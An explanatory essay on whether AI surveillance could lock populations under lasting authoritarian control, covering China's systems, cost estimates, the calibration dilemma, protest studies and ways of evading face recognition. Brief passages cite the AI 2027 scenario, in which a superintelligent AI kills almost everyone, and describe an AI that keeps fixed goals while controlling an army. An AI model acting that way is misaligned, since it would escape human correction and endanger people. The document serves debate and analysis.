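# Could AI and networked technology lock populations under control, and could engineers break it?

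## The two arguments and what each must show

Writers on technology and politics disagree about whether governments or companies could use artificial intelligence (AI), surveillance and control of networks to keep whole populations under a rule that people can neither leave nor change. Parts of such a system already exist. In Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, the economist Noah Smith quotes reporting in The Atlantic that police in Xinjiang, in western China, have forced Uighur residents to install phone apps that search chat logs for Quran verses, and that software compares faces on street cameras with pictures that officers took at "health checks". The Iranian government has responded to protests with shutdowns, which are deliberate cuts of all or nearly all internet access in a region or country. People can use a virtual private network (VPN) or the Tor network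 to reach blocked sites, and a satellite terminal to bypass the national network. Such software and equipment are called circumvention tools.

The control argument is that powerful institutions could use AI and networks to hold populations under lasting control. Some people expect this to happen once AI is strong enough. The engineers' argument is that such control is fragile because independent, skilled technologists can break or bypass it. Each argument combines several claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

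### The control argument

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches which global problems people should spend their careers on, gives a careful version of the lock-in argument. It considers the risk of "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever. Such a regime would have to emerge, come to dominate a large part of the world, and then entrench itself. The first step needs little argument, since about half of the world's countries are already autocracies, according to V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy. The harder questions are how tight the control can get, how the rest of the world responds, and how long the control lasts.

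The argument about tightness is that near-complete control of a population is achievable. Twentieth-century secret police needed people to read letters and follow suspects, so they could watch only some of the population some of the time. Smith points out that no earlier civilisation could monitor everyone's face and private messages from one place, and he thinks AI makes the job easier. He wrote this in 2020, when China still used many human watchers, and he called the fully automated version science fiction. He also says, in capitals, that he does not believe the theory, though he cannot quite dismiss it.

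The control argument also depends on the claim that no free outside world will undo the control. In the extreme case, one state conquers the world or captures a future world government, and no outside world remains. 80,000 Hours suspects that a regime is more likely to entrench itself in one great power. Free countries would then still exist, and anyone making the control argument must show that they cannot or will not help. Smith gives one reason to fear this. In his theory, social media lets waves of protest paralyse open societies, while closed societies use censorship to avoid paralysis, and great-power rivalry becomes a test of endurance that the free countries lose.

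The remaining claim is that control lasts. This is usually called lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that has become extremely hard or impossible to reverse. So far, dictators have died and their successors have changed things. 80,000 Hours suggests that a ruler could prevent such changes by leaving an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system, with digital error correction to keep the AI's goals constant.

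The odds are low because all of this has to go right for the dictator. 80,000 Hours roughly calculates the risk of stable totalitarianism at under 1% over about the next century. Its calculation includes a 5% chance of success for a dictator who has the technical means and tries. (The economist Bryan Caplan also says 5%, but for a world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts a thousand or more.) The estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects people to resist. That resistance includes the engineers' efforts, so the low estimate is no reason for them not to act. Control also need not last millennia to be worth worrying about. A system that held one country for sixty years would fall far short of stable totalitarianism, but its subjects would still spend most of their lives under it.

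It also matters who is in control. *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (Cohen, 2025) distinguishes two complaints about technological power. Some critics worry that digital tools increase the state's power to track, sort, censor and jail people. Others worry about the giant platform companies, which in practice set the terms on which people trade, socialise and take part in politics.

A state can send police after someone who refuses to comply, while a company can close that person's account, and the harm then depends on what the account was for. Market dominance alone is weaker than either power. A firm that sells most of the world's office software may overcharge and may deserve an antitrust case, but a customer who leaves loses only money or convenience. Dominance becomes control when people who refuse the firm's terms lose their wages, banking, proof of identity or means to communicate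 with others, and no rival can supply a substitute.

States often use a dominant company's position to exert control. Such a company can be a chokepoint, a place that traffic, software, money or chips must pass through and where they can be blocked. Smith recounts that in 2019 Apple removed the news app Quartz from its Chinese App Store after the Chinese government complained about coverage of the Hong Kong protests, so the police did not have to visit individual readers. The technologist Mallory Knodel, in The Fulcrum's *Censorship Should Be Obsolete by Now. Why Isn't It?*, recalls that people in her field used to call the big platforms "too big to block" and hoped that their size would shield users from censors. She now finds governments and companies more closely aligned than ever, though she notes that Google has resisted China and Russia, and that Signal and Apple have threatened to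 leave the British market.

### The engineers' argument

The reply rests on the claims that large systems of control have many flaws and that one working way to break them can spread to everyone with almost no extra effort. Suppose a censor blocks ten thousand sites and one programmer writes software that disguises forbidden traffic as ordinary web browsing. Once that hard work is done, everyone else only has to download the software.

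Research on dictatorships gives some support to the claim about flaws. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys this research and describes how rulers often surround themselves with loyal but incompetent subordinates, because competent ones are more dangerous to the ruler. A surveillance bureaucracy staffed this way will make mistakes.

The claim about copying goes back to the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and mathematicians who wanted to use cryptography to limit the power of the state. Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, wrote their founding text, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, in mid-1988, handed it out at a cryptography conference that year and read it aloud at the group's first meeting in September 1992. May (1992) expected encryption and untraceable networks to transform governments' ability to regulate, tax and control economic life,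 and thought ten more years of faster computers would make the change "essentially unstoppable". He acknowledged that tax evaders and drug dealers would use the same tools, and he foresaw anonymous markets for assassination and extortion. Encryption did spread, but governments still collect taxes.

Hughes (1993) states the point about copying plainly in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. Cypherpunks write code and publish it free for the whole world, he says, and "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". Some of them experimented with anonymous remailers, which hide a message's sender by passing the message through several servers, and sketched schemes for digital cash. Hack Curio's *Cypherpunks Write Code* links these experiments to WikiLeaks and Bitcoin. But Hughes also says that privacy extends only as far as "the cooperation of one's fellows in society", so the code protects people only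 if others run it too.

The period's best-known slogan, that the net treats censorship as damage and routes around it, comes from John Gilmore, a co-founder of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, a mailing-list post, found its earliest appearance in a book by Howard Rheingold from September 1993. Gilmore later told Giganews that he had been talking about Usenet, a discussion system in which many independent servers passed copies of messages to one another. The remark described Usenet almost literally, because if one server dropped a message, its neighbours could get it by another path. A country whose traffic leaves through a handful of state-licensed operators has far fewer spare paths. *Censorship and Global Cyberculture*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the slogan with the many cases of successful censorship that the scholars Jack Goldsmith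 and Tim Wu described.

Barlow (1996) went furthest in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, telling governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". In his covering email, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), he explained that he was responding to a new US telecommunications law under which, he complained, a swear word online could cost $250,000. In the later lines of the declaration, which Crick (2017) reposted in *21st anniversary of "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace"*, Barlow says that people can reproduce anything the mind creates "infinitely at no cost". Shortly afterwards he concedes that governments still rule "our bodies". This is a large concession because, even if a program can be copied for free, a government can still find the person running it.

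Easy copying helps the authorities too. Whoever controls the update channel for a country's phones can push a repair to all of them overnight, about as easily as the dissident published the break. So a great deal depends on how long a break keeps working, whether it needs physical equipment such as a satellite dish, and whether ordinary people hear of it. *The Quick vs. the Strong* (Schneier, 2017) describes contests of this sort, between dissidents and the Chinese government or between pirates and media companies, as the quick against the strong.

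The cypherpunks' successors talk less about taxes and more about human rights. The Human Rights Foundation's *How Freedom Tech Is Pushing Back Against Digital Authoritarianism* (2026) uses "freedom tech" to mean work against facial recognition, mandatory digital IDs and debanking (cutting people off from bank accounts), whether by governments or corporations. Others meet at SplinterCon, an event about getting through shutdowns and heavy censorship. Knodel, who sits on its programme committee, says censorship is a solved technical problem that lacks political will. She thinks the real failure is that the largest companies do not build known circumvention techniques into their networks. If she is right, that is a problem for the engineers' argument, because the outcome depends as much on the leaders of a few companies as on independent technologists.

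### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, has developed the engineers' position into something closer to a programme. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants to selectively speed up technologies that protect people rather than harm them, and that spread power rather than concentrate it. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He thinks defence and decentralisation depend on each other. Small free communities can survive where defence is easy, but where attack is easy he expects either a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, or a protector who takes charge permanently. The technologies he favours include indoor air filtering, open-source vaccines and secure software.

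Six months later, in *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied this to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one branch of the scenario, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one side godlike powers and leaves everybody else's defences roughly where they were. He argues that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

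How far ahead anyone can get depends on who has access to compute and capable AI models. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. If compute is scarce and one owner has all the frontier models, Buterin's condition for hopeless defence comes close to holding. Good open-weight models that run on widely available chips make that condition less likely to hold.

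*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied and would also produce the defensive technology, so they could withhold it or build it badly. Buterin's defences need a world with several competing AI powers, and he gives more good reasons to want that world than to expect it.

Buterin expects software security to favour defenders in the end, because developers with AI bug-finders will remove flaws before they release the code, at least in the components that matter most. That would protect a dissident's phone, but it would also protect the interior ministry's servers by removing the flaws that anyone breaking into them relies on. In the long run, engineers who build unbreakable tools are therefore counting on the opposite outcome from engineers who try to break the state's tools.

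The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that his approach might work over half a century but that strong AI may be only a few years away. In response, he proposes legal liability for AI harms and, if that is too weak, an ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. Although Buterin advocates decentralisation, this would create a global chokepoint. He tries to limit its power by exempting consumer hardware and by making each signature cover every industrial chip or none, so that nobody could use it to switch off a single rival. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) uses a newer phrase, "sanctuary technology", for systems that provide safety and coordination without taking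 away individual freedom.

### How authoritarian rule has ended

Both arguments are partly about history, since lasting control would have to block the ways populations have escaped it before. The best figures are for coups. Egorov and Sonin cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by irregular means between 1945 and 2002, coups deposed 205, more than two-thirds. The total excludes natural deaths and orderly handovers. It also counts rulers rather than systems of government. New authoritarian leaders usually take power by overthrowing the old one, and the population may notice little other change.

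Coups are possible because no dictator rules alone. Rulers need a coalition of officers, officials and party men, and in many regimes rival factions share power because none can defeat the others. When the balance between them breaks, the regime can fall or change course without violence. AI might prevent this by making the coalition unnecessary. It might equally create a new way for regimes to fall, the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the human supporters that earlier plotters needed.

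Mass protest has brought regimes down fairly peacefully, as in Czechoslovakia and Poland at the end of the 1980s, but it has also led to civil war, as in Russia in 1917. Egorov and Sonin note that some rulers hand over power under the threat of revolution alone, so the possibility of protest can matter even when nobody is protesting.

Protest depends on what people know, and Egorov and Sonin include a small model of how far censorship can control that knowledge. Citizens want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one. They think the ruler is strong with probability θ, which is below one half, so with no news they would remove him. The ruler sets up media that always report "keep" when he is strong and sometimes report it when he is weak. Citizens know about the slant, and they follow a "keep" report as long as it leaves him at least as likely to be strong as weak. The media can therefore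 report a false "keep" in at most a share θ/(1−θ) of the weak cases, which makes his overall chance of staying in power 2θ. If θ is 0.3, censorship raises that chance from zero to 60%.

The model also considers a ruler who can sometimes rewrite the report after the fact. Once the chance of that passes θ/(1−θ), about 43% in this example, citizens stop believing any report and he is back at zero. A ruler can therefore gain less from total control of the news than from partial control. But the model assumes that citizens can act together once they have made up their minds, and surveillance is aimed at stopping them from doing so.

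War and succession are the other familiar ways out of authoritarian rule. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. Succession is less dependable. North Korea's Kim family has passed power down twice and ruled since the late 1940s. Comparison with freer countries is the hardest route to count because it works slowly, through broadcasts, travel, relatives abroad and foreign websites, and usually contributes to one of the others. Smith judges that China's "Great Firewall", its national internet filter, effectively keeps foreign information out.

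These routes apply to governments. Nobody stages a coup against a payments company, whose users need a rival, a regulator or a court.

Cypherpunk tools such as encryption mainly affect protest and people's ability to compare their country with freer ones. Coups are by far the most common way dictators lose power in Svolik's count, but they depend on armed people trusting one another, and encryption helps only slightly with that. So the questions for any technology are which route out of dictatorship it would close and whether engineers could keep that route open.

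| Route | What technology would have to do to close it | What engineers could try to keep open |
|---|---|---|
| Splits among the elite | Expose waverers before they find one another | Private channels between insiders, and leaks |
| Coups | Replace the soldiers and officials who might turn on the ruler | Safeguards against one person commanding automated forces |
| Mass protest | Pick out organisers early and cut or filter the network | Messaging, anonymity and news during unrest |
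| Succession | Carry a ruler's policy past death through an AI | Ways to inspect, alter or switch off that AI |
| War and outside pressure | Give one state a lead that no rival can match | Wide access to compute and open-weight models |
| Comparison with freer countries | Block outside information, or leave no freer country to look at | Circumvention tools that ordinary people can use |

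## Watching a whole population: cost, errors and effects

A government that wants to find protest organisers before they draw a crowd has to collect records of what people do, attach the records to names, work out which ones matter and send someone to act. Working out which records mattered used to be the slow part, because only people could read them. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for some 16.4 million people, or one for every 180 citizens. With its roughly 180,000 informers included, the ratio was about one to 60. Even so, the Stasi gathered more data than its analysts could process, according to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025).

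Computers made surveillance data easier to collect long before they made it easier to review, and review is the part of surveillance that AI changes most. The journalist James Ball worked on The Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), he recalls that the agency had spent billions of dollars on bulk collection and could show Congress only that the collection had helped catch one $8,500 donation to a Somali militant group. He adds that London has cameras everywhere but nobody watches what they record.

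### From record to arrest

China has the largest data collection system. Weber counts 700 million surveillance cameras there, one for every two people, and more mobile phones than citizens. Police also use camera drones. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that one police unit in the south-eastern city of Jiujiang said in 2024 that it had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres. People still collect much of the data. "Grid workers", who are usually paid, each watch an assigned neighbourhood and report incidents through a phone app.

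In the United States, companies collect much of the data. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before demanding long-term phone location records from a carrier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel therefore goes a little too far in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) when he writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. He also writes that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant, a practice the Court did not rule on in Carpenter. Private firms also run cameras for the police. Ball points to a case in which officers used number-plate readers made by the company Flock to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis. Encrypted messages are harder to collect, though an informer in a group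 chat can read them.

A record is of little use until someone links it to a person. Face recognition software turns a picture into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among lists made from identity photos. A 2018 police contract from Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people. People often reveal who owns an online account through a single careless login. Ball's example is someone who connects an anonymous TikTok account to a shop for a discount. The shop has the customer's name and address, so whoever buys both sets of data can put a name to the account. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), proposes that AI developers track mass de-anonymisation as a risk, as they do cyberattacks and bioweapons.

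Large systems also tend to get stuck at the linking stage. Weber describes how Chinese cities and provinces bought equipment from different firms, so police software often did not work with other departments' software in the same city. Officials have spent about fifteen years connecting these systems. Two shared platforms now cover the Beijing region, with 109 million people, and the Shanghai region, with 174 million, which together hold about a fifth of the country's population. Data from Tibet still passes through layers of officials, who may have reasons to edit it.

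A language model lets an officer search images using ordinary words, whereas older software could only sort them into categories its makers had chosen in advance. Weber says the latest models can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its "City Brain", a platform that pools cameras, sensors and government records, had added the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The same month, police in Weiyuan County said that their own DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. These are the buyers' own announcements, and Ryan and colleagues judge that the use of generative AI in such platforms is still at a fairly early stage. But *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that widely available chatbots can already classify text, map social networks and write code, which are all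 capabilities that existing state systems use. Russia's Oculus project, for example, detects banned text and monitors the people who share it.

DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly to be used for surveillance, because there is little money in serving such small groups. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese state is paying for models that can handle these languages, with the stated aim of monitoring communications in them.

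Scoring software goes further than search software by estimating what a person will do next. China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026) collects patents for such systems. The Fujian Police Academy proposes an AI that would use sound sensors, cameras and official reports to warn of a "mass incident" as it forms, and would review the recordings of any it missed. A university in Chongqing designed a system to assess petitioners, people who bring grievances to officials. It rates them as high risk if they post inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, have had no steady work for over a year, or have stayed indoors for seven days or more. It is uncertain whether police will ever fully deploy these systems.

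Shanghai launched its 206 System in 2019 to link the files of police, prosecutors and courts, and uses it for advice on arrest and bail. Two academics with inside access, whose work Ryan and colleagues cite, found that it weighs more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors tell the defence what the system recommends without fully disclosing the data or accuracy figures behind it.

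The last step is acting on what the system finds, and people still do most of this work. As Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, "seeing is not enforcing". A Chinese police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street with a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Chinese police robots are allowed to point out suspicious behaviour but not to make arrests. However, a city platform that Lenovo introduced in March 2025, first for Wuyishan and Yichang, can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Weber gives the hypothetical example of such a platform barring protesters from public transport.

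Democracies run some of the same machinery. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

| Country | System |
|---|---|
| United States | Flock's number-plate readers |
| United Kingdom | Police vans with live face recognition |
| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck, which screened welfare applications in Amsterdam |
| Israel | Lavender, which the army used to mark people in Gaza as targets |
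| China | The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which flags people in Xinjiang |
| Russia | Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both kinds of regime, though in different mixtures. They had expected the features to differ sharply. One was that the staff who were supposed to check the machine did not follow the rules, so human oversight was required but did not happen in practice. Another was fragmentation, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for misuse when a company owns the cameras and many separate agencies search them.

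### The price of reading every camera

Patel's essay includes an estimate of what it would cost to have AI look at every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (a token is the unit in which a model reads text or images), and an open-weight model that costs $0.10 per million tokens. The arithmetic is:

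100 million cameras × 8,640 frames a day × 365 days × 1,000 tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year

3.15 × 10¹⁷ tokens × $0.10 per million ≈ $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to about $30 billion. It comes to $315 per camera, or a little over $90 for each American. Human labour on the same scale would cost far more. At the Stasi's ratio of one full-time officer per 180 people, the United States would need about 1.9 million officers. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $190 billion, six times Patel's figure. The two services differ, however, because a Stasi informer could report what a friend said at dinner, while a camera over a car park can't.

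The number of cameras seems reasonable. The forum post *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a court brief, filed by employees of OpenAI and Google, that puts the number of American cameras at about 70 million in 2018. But the brief's list includes shops and car parks, so many of the cameras belong to private owners. The government would first have to get their images by purchase, order or agreement, and Patel's estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining, moving and storing them.

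One frame every ten seconds is enough to notice a crowd or a parked van, but not to follow anyone reliably. A pedestrian walks about 14 metres in that time and a car in town covers well over 100, so either can cross a camera's view between frames. However, most cameras show empty spaces most of the time, and a simple motion detector could skip those frames at almost no cost. Patel also counts only the model's input. Notes on each frame would cost extra, and sellers usually charge more for output than for input.

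| Change to Patel's assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
| Nine frames in ten skipped because nothing moved | $3.2 billion |
| A 100-token note on each frame, at four times the reading price | $44 billion |

The US government could afford most of these sums if it wanted to. Recognising faces does not require a language model. Weber describes cameras and drones with small built-in processors that can pick a fugitive's face out of a crowd, so the expensive model has to process only what they send on.

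Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. That would bring the cost to about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and he suggests that by 2030 watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House. He gives no source for the rate. Prices have fallen quickly because small models can now do what only large ones could, chips have improved and sellers have undercut one another, but none of these trends has to continue at the same pace. By 2030, the 2026 cost would fall to about $3 million at a tenfold annual drop, $390 million at a threefold drop and $2 billion if prices only halved each year. Any large state can pay $2 billion, so the conclusion holds at all three rates. A faster fall would also make surveillance affordable for others, such as a city police force or a small dictatorship.

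A government that can afford the processing may still lack the chips to do it. Patel's scheme needs 10 billion tokens a second, day and night. If one AI chip could read 20,000 tokens a second with a small model, the scheme would need half a million chips. A country that could not buy that many would have to look less often or at fewer places. For the United States, though, Ball's view that pervasive surveillance is now a matter of policy and budget seems right about reading the pictures, but it leaves open whether the software can tell an organiser from everybody else.

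### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI cannot identify a regime's opponents without serious mistakes. Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone must choose the score above which the police investigate. A low threshold flags more innocent people as threats (false positives), while a high one misses more real opponents (false negatives). They call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that more data and better engineering will not remove it.

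The dilemma is severe because organisers are rare. Take a country with 80 million adults, of whom 8,000, or one in 10,000, organise opposition. Suppose the software detects 90% of them. It then finds 7,200 and misses 800. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, it adds about 800,000 innocent people to the list. In general, if a share p of the population are organisers, the software detects a share d of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of flagged people who really are organisers is:

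p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| False positive rate | Organisers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,200 | about 800,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 7,200 | about 80,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 7,200 | about 8,000 | 47% |

So software that clears 99% of innocent people still produces a list on which fewer than one name in a hundred belongs. Even if it wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent people, more than half of the names from a single pass are wrong. If the software rescored everyone daily and made fresh mistakes each time, that rate would produce nearly three million false flags a year. In practice it would probably flag many of the same people over and over.

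The table also shows a weakness in the claim that the problem is structural. Any one piece of software always has to trade one error against the other, but the better software in the bottom row catches as many organisers as the software in the top row, with a hundredth of the false alarms. Whether the dilemma can hurt a regime therefore depends on how good the software is, and published error rates for working police systems are scarce.

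Surveillance software is likely to be worse at identifying political opponents than at recognizing faces. Police can check whether they arrested the right fugitive, but they have no reliable list of secret opponents to train the software on. Fear keeps people from writing what they think, so repression removes the examples the software needs, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out about censorship software. Posts from foreign platforms are a poor substitute because people inside China write about politics differently. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) observes that authoritarian governments run quiet opinion polls and petition systems to learn what people have stopped saying. Officials also distort the data. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli, in the interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that local leaders in China play down signs of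 unrest because Beijing wants to see stability, and the software then learns from their reports.

Anastasopoulos and Lian take most of their evidence from China. Since March 2022 the government has required large platforms to register any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and to update the filing when the system changes. They read this as a bureaucracy for deciding how much error to tolerate. They also describe "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until people rebel and then abruptly loosen it. Their main example is the zero-covid policy, under which local officials enforced lockdowns for almost three years. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation. In the interview Anastasopoulos adds the Henan bank scandal, in which depositors who wanted to protest were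 labelled covid-positive so that they could not travel.

This shows that excessive control can provoke a retreat, but it is weaker evidence about errors in prediction. The registry covers what platforms recommend to their users, not whom the police suspect. Lockdowns confined whole districts on purpose and didn't depend on software misidentifying residents. In Henan, somebody deliberately gave healthy people a false label, which is an abuse of the system rather than a misclassification by it. The IJOP in Xinjiang is a closer example. Early versions wrongly rated some people as high risk, Ryan and colleagues report, but the authorities ordered police to follow the system without question and did not loosen control in response to the errors.

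### Second checks and the uses of fear

A flag doesn't harm an innocent person until somebody acts on it, and a government can check first. Spending one working day on each of the roughly 807,000 people on the list from the 1% example would keep about 3,700 officers busy for a year, which a police state of 80 million adults could probably manage even without AI. At Patel's price, an AI model could read ten million tokens about each person, the length of many thick books, for a dollar per person.

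If that second check again kept 90% of the organisers and cleared 99% of the others, about 6,500 organisers and 8,000 innocent people would remain flagged. The check would cost less than a million dollars and raise the share of correct flags from under 1% to 45%, but the regime would miss about 1,500 organisers instead of 800.

But the second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. An organiser's cousin, the taxi driver who often takes her home and a journalist who interviews her all look suspicious in phone and location records. A second model that reads the same records will tend to suspect the same three people. New information helps much more, for example from an informer, a phone search or a month of closer watching. Some of that needs people, and most of it takes time. Cheap follow-up therefore weakens the dilemma considerably for slow, quiet investigations,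 but less for a sudden protest, when officials must decide within hours whom to stop.

Some regimes may not want to clear the innocent, since arbitrary arrests frighten people. Anastasopoulos thinks this eventually backfires, because authoritarian rule depends on people believing that they will be left alone if they comply. That belief can probably survive many errors, though. In the example, organising raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1% to 90%. Staying at home is much safer, and would be even if the false positive rate were ten times higher.

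Anger is the bigger risk for the ruler. If just one in a hundred of the 800,000 falsely flagged people started organising as a result, the opposition would double. A government can limit this risk by concentrating its errors on a group that the majority does not identify with. If all 800,000 false flags fell on a minority with four million adults, one in five of those adults would be wrongly flagged, while the other 76 million adults would see no errors and might feel safer. Xinjiang looks more like this case than like the zero-covid lockdowns, which angered people in many cities at once.

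Fear also depends on what people think the system can detect. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a summary of the research, describes a "panopticon bluff", in which the authorities benefit from citizens' false belief that surveillance is total. There is some evidence that this belief fades. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and learn the real consequences of breaking a rule. That concerns routine compliance, and someone who has stopped worrying about the camera at a crossing may still be afraid to organise a strike.

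### What happened to protest in China

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of such technology is *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They compared these with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and firms that make face-recognition AI, found in government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019.

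They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more. For each prefecture (a unit of local government below the province), they compared purchases in one quarter with unrest in the quarter before, allowing for lasting differences between places and for nationwide changes over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter.

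Unrest and police purchases of face recognition might both have risen for some other reason, such as a fast-growing local economy. Beraja and colleagues tested this using the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can change whether a protest happens on a given day, especially when people are protesting elsewhere in the country, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect on purchases, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police forces that bought more face recognition later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

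It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly protest-friendly weather affected unrest in different places. It had less effect in prefectures that had already built up more police AI. Similar AI used by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that police use was responsible. Apart from this difference in the effect of weather, they found only a weak effect of earlier purchases on later unrest. They do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

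The sales helped the industry grow. Within two years of a first contract from a police force in an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was three times as likely to start exporting. A regime that buys tools of control can therefore pay for the development of newer ones. But the data end before police had language models, and a contract does not prove that anyone used the system well.

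Later work helps to separate the effect of cameras from that of face recognition. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone was not reliably linked to a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, protests were rarer within 200 metres of the cameras, and some seem to have moved a little further away. The paper's explanation is that face recognition lets police identify organisers and reach them before a crowd gathers. However, its abstract reports associations, and cities that bought face recognition may also have tightened control in other ways.

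Ordinary crime may respond to cameras differently than protest does. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that crime fell more steeply between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, most clearly for crimes committed in public view. A thief can wait for an unwatched street or give up, but protesters want people to see them and can accept a camera if they think the police will not pick them out.

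Monitoring the state's own staff seems to matter too. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports on a study of 51,611 government contracts by the sociologist Han Zhang and his team. Some cities make grid workers carry phones that track their movements and upload live photos to prove they are on patrol, and protests fell in those cities. Such monitoring costs less than watching everyone, and the public minds it less. The drop in protests suggests that much of the earlier weakness came from workers skipping their rounds, more than from a shortage of information.

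None of this prevented the two crowds that Weber describes as the authorities' notable failures. In November 2022 thousands of people joined protests, many holding up blank sheets of paper, and those in Shanghai were protesting over a fire more than 3,000 kilometres away. Two years later tens of thousands of students cycled 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to have fun and eat breakfast there. Officials could watch the rides for weeks, but the numbers still surprised them, and they shut the rides down in a hurry. Face recognition helps police find the person behind a plan, but it helps much less when a crowd forms because an idea spreads among people who have never organised anything.

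### Hiding from the cameras

Engineers and protesters have tried to make face recognition fail, most simply with masks. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 89 face-recognition programs on photographs with digitally added masks. The best programs failed to match about 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of masked ones, and many others failed on 20 to 50% of the masked faces. When it tested newer programs later that year, some developers had cut their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. The pandemic had given companies a reason to learn to recognize people from their eyes and brows, which carry a lot of information. A mask also doesn't prevent tracking if the wearer's phone is reporting its position.

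Patterned clothing targets an earlier step, in which software detects that a person is in the picture. In 2020, researchers from Northeastern University, MIT and IBM printed a T-shirt that hid its wearer from a common detection program 57% of the time in real scenes. But a camera takes many frames, and the software has to detect the wearer in only one of them. If each frame were an independent chance, the wearer would stay hidden through ten frames about 0.4% of the time. The pattern also has to suit the detector, and people rarely know which one the police use.

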